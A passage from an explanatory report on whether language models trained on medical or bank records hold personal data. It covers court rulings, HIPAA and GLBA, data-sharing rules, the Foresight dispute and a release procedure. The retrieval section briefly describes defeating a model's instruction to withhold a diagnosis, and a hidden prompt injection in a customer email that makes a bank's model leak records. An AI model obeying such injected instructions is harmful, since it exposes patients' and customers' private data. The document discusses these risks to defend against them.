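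Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive directly or with technical help. The court found that the model's parameters met this definition, even though nobody can identify a separate file inside the model that holds a song. It compared them with an MP3 file, which discards part of the original sound but still counts as a copy, and with a type of image file that scatters a picture's information. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training data, but not copies that remain in the model.

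OpenAI argued that users could provoke such output. As an example, it had the chatbot solve 13 small word puzzles and join the answers, which produced lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that a user who steers a model this heavily might be responsible for the result, but held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers to GEMA's plain questions. Likewise, in tests on patients' notes, output from a short prompt with appointment details is better evidence against the hospital than output from a prompt that already contains most of the answer.

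The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (August 2026) also describes it as under appeal. On 31 July 2026, the court that issued the OpenAI ruling again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno. It found that storing protected songs in the model infringed copyright. According to CMS, that judgment is not final either.

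Lawyers disagree about the reasoning. Förster (2026) quotes one German scholar who finds the OpenAI judgment convincing at its core, and another who objects that the parameters do not represent any particular work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that the Suno ruling contradicts a British court's decision in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court referred to a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, which was expected to clarify some of these questions.

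Even a final ruling for GEMA would not settle whether a hospital model counts as personal data, because copyright protects an author's wording and data-protection law protects information about a person. A model could disclose Calder's diagnosis without copying her doctor's note, or copy a standard paragraph that reveals nothing about her. The lyrics were also repeated far more widely than any patient's note. The judgment is most useful as an answer to Hamburg's technical argument, because the Munich court accepted that a text can remain in a model after being converted into tokens and parameters.

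### Hospital models under HIPAA

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that US federal privacy statutes regulate particular organisations and what they do with identifiable information. Stout also argues that no major federal privacy statute treats a model's parameters as stored records, and that liability normally begins when someone discloses or misuses information.

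A company that trains a general model on web text is not subject to HIPAA merely because some of the pages mention someone's health. HIPAA does apply to a hospital that trains on its own patients' notes, and to contractors that handle those notes for it.

HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable notes without patients' permission for its own operations, which include assessing and improving the quality of care. Training a model to help its staff summarise records could qualify. If the main aim is to produce knowledge that applies beyond the hospital, the work counts as research, and the hospital normally needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. It can instead give researchers a limited dataset, without names and most other direct identifiers, under a data use agreement.

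An AI company working for the hospital may use the notes only as HIPAA and its contract allow, so it cannot simply add them to the training data for its own commercial model. These limits do not apply to notes the hospital has properly de-identified.

HIPAA's definition of protected health information covers information in any form or medium, so information in a model's parameters can qualify. In January 2025, when explaining its proposed security rules, HHS stated that HIPAA protects electronic health information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered organisation maintains for its healthcare functions.

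The HHS statement is not a regulation, and HHS did not explain how to tell whether a model contains a patient's information, so a hospital still has to test for that. But the statement contradicts the claim that HIPAA never applies to a model's parameters. Hospitals that have trained a model on identifiable notes should protect its parameters as they would protect the notes, unless they have good evidence that nobody can recover patients' information from the model.

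Releasing a model is riskier than keeping it in-house. Under HIPAA, disclosure includes giving people outside the organisation access to protected information. If outsiders can extract patients' records from a model's published parameters, the hospital probably disclosed those records by publishing the model, even if no one has extracted them. No court appears to have decided such a case.

### Banks and shared financial data

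The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal privacy law for banks, requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share nonpublic personal information, let them opt out of some sharing with unaffiliated companies, and keep the information secure. It does not generally restrict how a bank uses its own customers' data internally, so it leaves the bank much freer to train a model than the GDPR does.

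Sharing the data with an AI company is more restricted. A bank can often send customer information to a service provider without letting customers opt out, but the provider may generally use it only for the purpose it was sent for. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer complaints for a bank could not then use those complaints to improve a model it sells to others.

ICLE reads the Act to mean that a general-purpose developer does not become a financial institution by training on text about money, and that a model's parameters are not in themselves a disclosure of customer information. The first point is sound, but the second is less certain for a bank's own model, because the security rules cover customer records in paper, electronic or other form. No US financial regulator appears to have said whether a model that has memorised customers' messages is such a record. But if the model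 gave one customer's account number to another, the bank would clearly be responsible for a disclosure and a security failure.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply if a company uses a model to supply lenders with information about people's creditworthiness. The company would then have duties about the information's accuracy and who may receive it, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

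Budgeting apps and other companies also obtain bank records with the customer's permission. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that let them use the records to provide or improve the service the customer requested, but not to target advertising or to sell the data. The rule would probably have barred them from using the records to train a model for an unrelated product. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

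### California's definition

California comes closest in the United States to the European approach. Since January 2025, its main consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The legislature added this wording in a 2024 bill, AB 1008.

ICLE argues that California law does not expressly treat model weights (also called parameters) as personal information and instead regulates business practices. This is true only in the narrow sense that the statute refers to AI systems rather than weights. The brief also concludes that parameters fall outside the law unless a model's output reveals personal information. The amendment, which the brief does not discuss, weakens that conclusion because the amended definition requires only that the system be capable of revealing such information.

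The change has a limited effect on hospitals and banks, because California's law exempts health information that HIPAA or the state's own medical privacy law already covers, and financial information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The law therefore wouldn't normally cover Calder's clinic note. It could cover the questions about living with HIV that she typed into a commercial chatbot, if the company is large enough for the law to apply and trains a model that can repeat them.

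### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models without finding that those models memorised anything. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photographs. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW had to destroy algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, which makes home security cameras, to delete models derived from customers' videos that the company had reviewed unlawfully.

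These orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used, so proving that a model cannot reproduce a record would not necessarily protect the model from such an order. None of these orders concerned a language model trained on medical notes or bank messages, but the same remedy could apply if a company had deceived customers about such training.

In a closer financial example, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that scored customers' likelihood of default. Alipay had developed it with information that Kakao Pay had passed on without valid consent. The model returned a score rather than text, so the order did not concern word-for-word reproduction.

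In Europe, the consequences of unlawful training depend more on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to a model's later use if the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. If personal data remain in the model, the unlawful training may affect whether later use is lawful. A hospital that acquires such a model should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, would hold only the original developer responsible for the training.

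The EDPB says regulators can order the erasure of unlawfully used data or, where proportionate, of the model itself. Such an order works best while the developer still controls every copy.

### Are language models databases?

Stout argues more broadly that laws designed for databases fit language models badly. A clinic can look up Calder in its database, correct her diagnosis or delete her record, but it cannot reliably do any of these things in a model's parameters. Unlearning may leave the text recoverable, and retraining the model without her note is expensive.

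Because of this difference, a right to erasure is hard to apply to a finished model, and the decision to train one is more serious.

Stout also argues that memorisation is rare, citing tests in which recent large models completed about 1% to 4% of passages word for word. In the brief, Stout treats the 0.1% from the GPT-2 experiment as a rate of extraction, although it is only a lower bound. Stout acknowledges that tests on ordinary text do not directly show whether someone could obtain sensitive personal information.

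Almost all of this evidence comes from general models trained on web text. For those models, the research is broadly consistent with the brief's conclusion that a model is unlikely to reproduce a private fact that appeared only once. In Ronaghi and colleagues' audit, however, most of the revealing passages specific to one patient had appeared in only one note. This contradicts the brief's claim that unique personal text rarely reappears, at least for a model trained repeatedly on one collection of notes.

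The brief also describes phone numbers as highly predictable text, but only their format is predictable. The digits are hard to guess, like those of a bank account number.

Other parts of the argument are stronger. A false statement about someone is not evidence that a model memorised that person's record, and neither is a diagnosis that any doctor could infer from the prompt. The clinical audits support this distinction between memorisation and inference, since Ronaghi and colleagues' model relied mostly on inference when given only facts that an acquaintance might know. A law that treated every correct guess as a leaked record would restrict models for guesses that removing the record from the training data could not prevent.

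Stout's warning that broad rules could deter useful work is plausible too, though the brief does not measure the effect. A rule that treated every model trained on patients' data as personal data would cover a small, privately trained classifier as well as a text generator that reproduces notes. The EDPB avoids this by judging each model separately, but that makes it harder for small organisations to comply. A large bank can pay for repeated attacks on its model and document the results, while a small hospital may be unable to prove that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for every patient, and so may abandon a model that would have been safe.

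The brief argues that the law should focus on outputs and use instead. That could work for a model that stays on a hospital's servers, where the hospital can record each query, restrict who asks about a patient and shut the model down after a leak. It would protect Calder much less once the hospital had published the parameters, because nobody would be supervising the outputs and she might never learn that her husband had asked about her.

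## How hospitals, banks and AI companies restrict training

Organisations that hold private records began restricting training before courts had decided whether a trained model contains personal data. Some forbid outside companies to train on their records. Others allow training only on their own computers, or limit who may have the finished model or what it may be used for. Memorisation is one reason for these rules, but promises to patients, control over copies and public trust often matter more.

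### Bans on outside training

PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC hospital records, gives them only to researchers who have taken a research ethics course and signed a data use agreement. In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet explains that the agreement prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including online services. PhysioNet strongly recommends running language models locally.

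The same notice also sets conditions for researchers who use a cloud service, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban. The service must not store the data, train on it or let its staff read it. Even a service that claims to retain nothing may keep copies in logs or temporary storage, and PhysioNet says it cannot verify what any service does. Only the condition on training would prevent memorisation. The other two conditions protect against breaches and against employees reading the records, so they would be necessary even if models never memorised anything.

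UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers, also forbids researchers to let participants' data enter a publicly available generative model, even by accident. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, posting the data on a searchable site such as GitHub counts as a breach, because an AI company could collect it there for training.

AI companies also promise their customers limits on training. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to use conversations there to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products. Customers who rely on such a promise still need to know how long the company keeps their conversations, who can read them and whether it uses them to train smaller models, such as misuse filters.

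### Retrieval instead of training

A company that does not train on a customer's records can still use them through retrieval, in which software fetches the relevant records and adds them to the model's prompt. Suppose Ruth Calder's doctor asks when she last had a chest X-ray. The software checks which records the doctor may open and searches those for passages related to the question, usually by comparing numerical summaries of the question and each passage. It copies the closest matches into the prompt, and the model answers from them without any change to its parameters.

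This removes the risk of memorisation as long as nobody later trains on the saved prompts. It also lets corrections and deletions take effect without retraining. If the clinic corrects a mistaken diagnosis, the next answer uses the corrected version, and if it deletes a note, the model can no longer quote that note once the deletion reaches the search index and any saved copies.

The main remaining risk is that people see records they aren't allowed to see, so the software has to check permissions before it searches. If it puts Calder's whole file into the prompt and instructs the model not to reveal the HIV test, her privacy depends on the model following that instruction, and her husband may find a wording that gets round it. The software can also fetch the file of another patient with the same name. A customer's email to a bank may contain hidden instructions that make the model reveal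 other records it can access. The search index needs the same protection as the records, because it contains their text or a numerical version of it.

Retrieval works well for questions about one person's record, but it is a poor substitute for training when the useful information is a pattern across thousands of patients. Fine-tuning on the Yale records improved a model's diagnoses, and the model would not learn the same patterns from the current patient's file alone. Software could retrieve the files of similar past patients, but that would put their private details into a stranger's consultation.

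### Training inside a secure environment

A secure research environment, also called a trusted research environment (TRE), is a computer system in which approved researchers can analyse records but not download them. Anything they want to take out has to pass a check, often called an airlock. Staff can check a table of averages for rows that describe too few people, but a file of model parameters is much harder to check. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from a Scottish environment, explains that people often cannot interpret the patterns a model has learned, which makes the risk of disclosure difficult to assess.

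For some designs, it is easy to tell whether a trained model would expose patient data. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new patient by finding the most similar past ones, normally stores the past patients' data, so exporting the model also exports that data. Testing a neural network requires the kinds of attack described earlier. In interim guidance on AI software, the MRC (2024), Britain's public funder of medical research, refers researchers to the GPT-2 extraction experiments and to GRAIMATTER, a set of 2022 recommendations on checking trained models before they leave these environments.

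Genomics England, which holds the genomes and health records of NHS patients with rare diseases and cancer, does not let researchers take out trained models. Under its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*, researchers may bring in a trained model with approval, train models on the data and take out suitable results. Genomics England will not approve a project that aims to take out a trained model. It is reviewing the ruleset, which gives no reason for the ban and makes no exception for a small model that passes every test.

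The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) links volunteers' answers in long-running studies to their official records. Its December 2025 policy let researchers ask to bring models into its environment but not take them out (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned both "under any circumstances" (UK LLC, 2026), citing concerns about disclosure, data security and unfair or biased results, and the need to keep AI acceptable to participants.

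Memorisation of participants' records can justify UK LLC's ban on exporting models but not its ban on importing them. A model from outside has not been trained on those records, and if researchers trained it on them inside, the export ban would stop it from leaving. The import ban makes work on text much harder, since researchers cannot start from an existing language model and would have to train one from scratch. UK LLC expects to let researchers bring in more as it understands the risks better.

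The European Health Data Space will let models leave its secure environments if they qualify as anonymous, which is less strict than banning all model exports. The staff who check what leaves these environments will have to decide which models qualify, and they will face the same difficulty as their British counterparts.

### Access to the finished model

A simple way to decide who may use a model is to apply the access rules for its training data. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information, and to share it only on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the records. If the model repeats a passage from a discharge summary, the user who sees it already had permission to read that summary. The rule requires no test for memorisation, but it restricts a small classifier that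 returns one number as much as it restricts a text generator.

UK Biobank's rules distinguish between a model's architecture, the design of the network, and the parameters it learns from participants' data. Researchers can license the architecture to anyone. They must return the parameters to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other approved researchers. They may also share the trained model with third parties unless it could do any of the following:

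- retrieve all or part of a participant's data;
- generate equivalent data about individuals, whether real or synthetic;
- give its users something comparable to a research environment with access to the individual records.

UK Biobank treats sharing such a model as equivalent to giving direct access to participants' data, which its agreement forbids. The first condition describes memorisation, while the second is broader and covers a generator of synthetic patients even if every patient is invented. UK Biobank therefore also protects its control over who uses its resource, since someone with a good synthetic copy might never apply for the real data.

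The weakness of these rules is that researchers decide whether their own models meet them. UK Biobank doesn't specify which test to use, how many attempts to make or what rate of successful retrieval is acceptable. Someone who has spent a year on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that it cannot retrieve any data, and a few failed prompts would seem to support that conclusion.

Banks have less need for published rules of this kind, because they mostly train on their own customers' data and keep the results in-house. They also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a competitor could use a model trained on millions of payment histories without having any of the customers. Bloomberg kept its language model private partly for a similar reason. Secrecy limits who can attack a bank's model, but it also means customers cannot tell whether anyone has tested the model for memorisation.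 An employee who can query it may still learn things about a customer that the job does not require.

### Records that leave by other routes

Restrictions on models don't protect records that someone can take directly. In April 2026 three sellers listed UK Biobank data on a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Hallam (2026), in *UK*, reports that one listing contained data on 500,000 people. According to UK Biobank (2026), the people involved had exported de-identified data on individual participants from its research platform, in one case after someone gained unauthorised access through a registered researcher's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions.

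No model memorised or reproduced anything in this incident. An employee who pastes patients' notes into an unapproved chatbot causes a similar failure, because the records leave the hospital's control at once, even if the provider never trains on them. Tests for memorisation cannot detect either case, and the remedies are different: account security, limits on exports and approved tools that staff are willing to use.

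UK Biobank has since tightened its controls. Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba* describes limits on file size, daily monitoring of exported files and a planned automated airlock that would block participants' data but let approved results through. UK Biobank also plans to make researchers delete data they downloaded under earlier rules, and to audit whether they have. It tells researchers that its automated tools search sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face for participants' data every day, and check newly published code within 24 hours.

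These controls work better for tables than for models. A model's parameters can hold a lot of training text, but a program that searches the model file for participant numbers or table rows would find nothing. An airlock therefore needs either a separate procedure for models or a rule like Genomics England's that keeps all models inside the research environment.

### Foresight and permission for a purpose

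The largest test of these arrangements so far is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on NHS records. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records cover about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. These events fall into over 40,000 types, such as diagnoses, procedures and medications.

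The Foresight project had most of the technical protections that privacy specialists recommend. The records were de-identified, and both the data and the trained model stayed in NHS England's secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power without access to either. When the project became public in May 2025, the Oxford researcher Luc Rocher warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model* that such rich data are very hard to de-identify. Rocher also said that models like this should remain under strict NHS control, a condition Foresight already met.

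NHS England nevertheless paused the project on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it. The pause followed objections from a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which had not known that data supplied by family doctors for Covid-19 research had been used to train an AI model. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator.

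The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2025) complained about how Foresight used patient data without mentioning memorisation. It said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they agreed to. Proving that Foresight had not memorised any patient's history would therefore not have resolved the complaint.

The approval process helps to explain the dispute. In *Medical Records*, the minister Merron (2025) told Parliament that independent advisers had reviewed the overall data-sharing agreement several times between 2020 and 2022, but not the individual projects under it. A committee of the research programme, which included an NHS representative, approved those projects. The last independent review was in November 2022, and Foresight's data continue for more than a year after that. Advisers who had accepted studies of heart disease and Covid-19 might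 have asked different questions about a generative model of almost the whole population.

Accounts of what followed are incomplete. When asked for its letters with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of the information in its September 2025 response (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The fullest account comes from medConfidential, a campaign group strongly opposed to the project. According to its *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO decided that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and that Health Data Research UK, the institute behind the programme, was not, which removed the basis of the complaint. The group also writes that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint having simply failed.

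The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model and evaluated its predictions, but had not yet asked to take any results out. medConfidential says that the project is still paused, and that eight other projects from the same programme went to NHS England's independent advisers after the dispute, most of which had to improve their applications first.

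Although the secure environment did not prevent the dispute, it let NHS England pause all use of Foresight by closing the researchers' access. This would have been impossible if the researchers had published the model's parameters.

A pause also gives Foresight's developers time to test for memorisation. They may need to test more thoroughly if they expand the model. NHS England describes plans to add clinicians' notes, and language models can repeat long passages of such notes.

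New rules on family doctors' data give more weight to consent. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) describes a scheme that lets a study receive its participants' data if they have explicitly agreed, or if mental capacity law allows research on people who cannot agree. This would not help a project like Foresight, which cannot ask 57 million people individually.

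The European Health Data Space instead lets people opt out of having their records used for research and other secondary purposes, and restricts what the data can be used for. The regulation allows the training of algorithms, but prohibits using the data to decide on job offers, exclude people from insurance or credit, or advertise. These prohibitions cover inferences as well as memorised text, so they would also stop an insurer from refusing to cover Calder because a model had guessed that she had HIV. They are hard to enforce, because an insurer need not reveal how it reached its decision.

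### What restrictions cost

The patients who benefit most from large shared datasets, such as those with rare diseases, are often also the most exposed by them. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital with 300,000 patients has about three cases, while a national dataset of 57 million people has about 570. NHS England makes this argument for Foresight, whose data include minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets often miss. Models trained under a rule that keeps each hospital's records separate may therefore be less accurate and, by Feldman's reasoning, more likely to memorise individual patients' records.

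A ban on exporting models also limits who can benefit from them. Suppose researchers at Genomics England train a model that recognises a rare disease from a patient's genome. They can publish its accuracy and apply it to other patients' genomes in the same environment, but a clinic elsewhere cannot use it, even though the people who contributed their records may have hoped it would.

Outside researchers also can't check a model that never leaves its secure environment. medConfidential points out that NHS England's case study still says Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although by the developers' own account no results had left the environment. An organisation that keeps a model inside such an environment needs to give independent testers access, because otherwise only the developers can check its claims about accuracy and privacy.

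Restrictions on sharing favour organisations that already have a lot of records. Visa and Revolut can train on payments from tens of millions of people without applying for access, while a university team must apply and may have to leave its model inside the secure environment where it was trained. Researchers in such an environment also depend on the computing power it provides, and Foresight needed two technology companies to supply it. UK Biobank reduces this advantage by requiring researchers to return their model parameters, so that other approved researchers can build on the work instead of repeating it.

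None of these organisations publishes its rules with an estimate of how much research they prevent. The benefit lost by not training is small if retrieval would answer the same questions, or if a model trained on public text does nearly as well, but large for a diagnostic tool that needs rare cases from many hospitals.

### A procedure for releasing a model

A hospital can use these rules and the test results from earlier sections to make a sequence of decisions. The same steps would work for a bank, with account numbers and customers' messages in place of clinical notes.

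1. Before any training, check that the permission for the records covers this purpose, and ask independent advisers to review the project itself rather than only the agreement it falls under. If the permission does not cover it, stop.
2. Try retrieval, public text or an existing model first. If one of them does the job, do not train on the records.
3. Decide who will use the model, because the later tests depend on what those people know. Randomly leave some patients from the same clinics out of training, so that testers have a fair comparison group.
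4. Remove names and other identifiers, and reduce repeated passages within each patient's file. Then train inside a secure environment with as few passes through the data as the task allows. If the hospital hopes to publish the parameters, train with differential privacy from the start, with the guarantee set for each patient and not each note.
5. Have people outside the development team attack the model, both before chat training and in the final compressed form. They should use prompts that a relative, a colleague or a stranger could write, and judge whether the output reveals private facts as well as whether it copies text.
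6. Choose the level of access from the results, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its intended users change.

The fifth step needs a threshold for flagging private passages. Suppose the hospital allows each user 100 attempts and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a user who uses all 100 on one prompt will obtain a given passage. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, testers must then flag every passage that a single attempt has more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing. Near-copies and paraphrases need separate tests.

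If testers check n randomly chosen patients and find no disclosures, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding none among 300 patients is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 270 people in a training set the size of Ronaghi and colleagues'. A hospital has all the notes and can automate most of the work, so it should test every patient if possible. Otherwise, it should make sure the sample includes people with rare diseases and people with long files.

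The table lists a suggested decision for each result. "Extra" disclosures are those the model makes about patients in its training data but not about similar patients left out of it.

| Result of the tests | Decision |
|---|---|
| Extra disclosures from facts that a relative or colleague might know | Do not release the model. Change the training and test again, or discard it. |
| Extra disclosures only from long extracts of the record | Limit the model to staff who may already read the same records. |
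| No extra disclosures, but no formal guarantee for each patient | Share it with approved users under an agreement, keep the parameters on the hospital's servers and log the queries. |
| No extra disclosures, and a strong formal guarantee for each patient | Consider publishing the parameters if the permission for the records allows it. |

The restriction in the third row will frustrate developers whose models have passed every test, but a hospital that keeps the parameters can still withdraw access if someone finds a better attack.

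Hospitals should decide separately how to protect the fact that a patient's records were used in training. If everyone in the training data has the same sensitive condition, anyone who learns that a patient's records were used also learns the diagnosis. In that case, a hospital that cannot afford to measure each patient's exposure should protect the model as it protects the list of patients.
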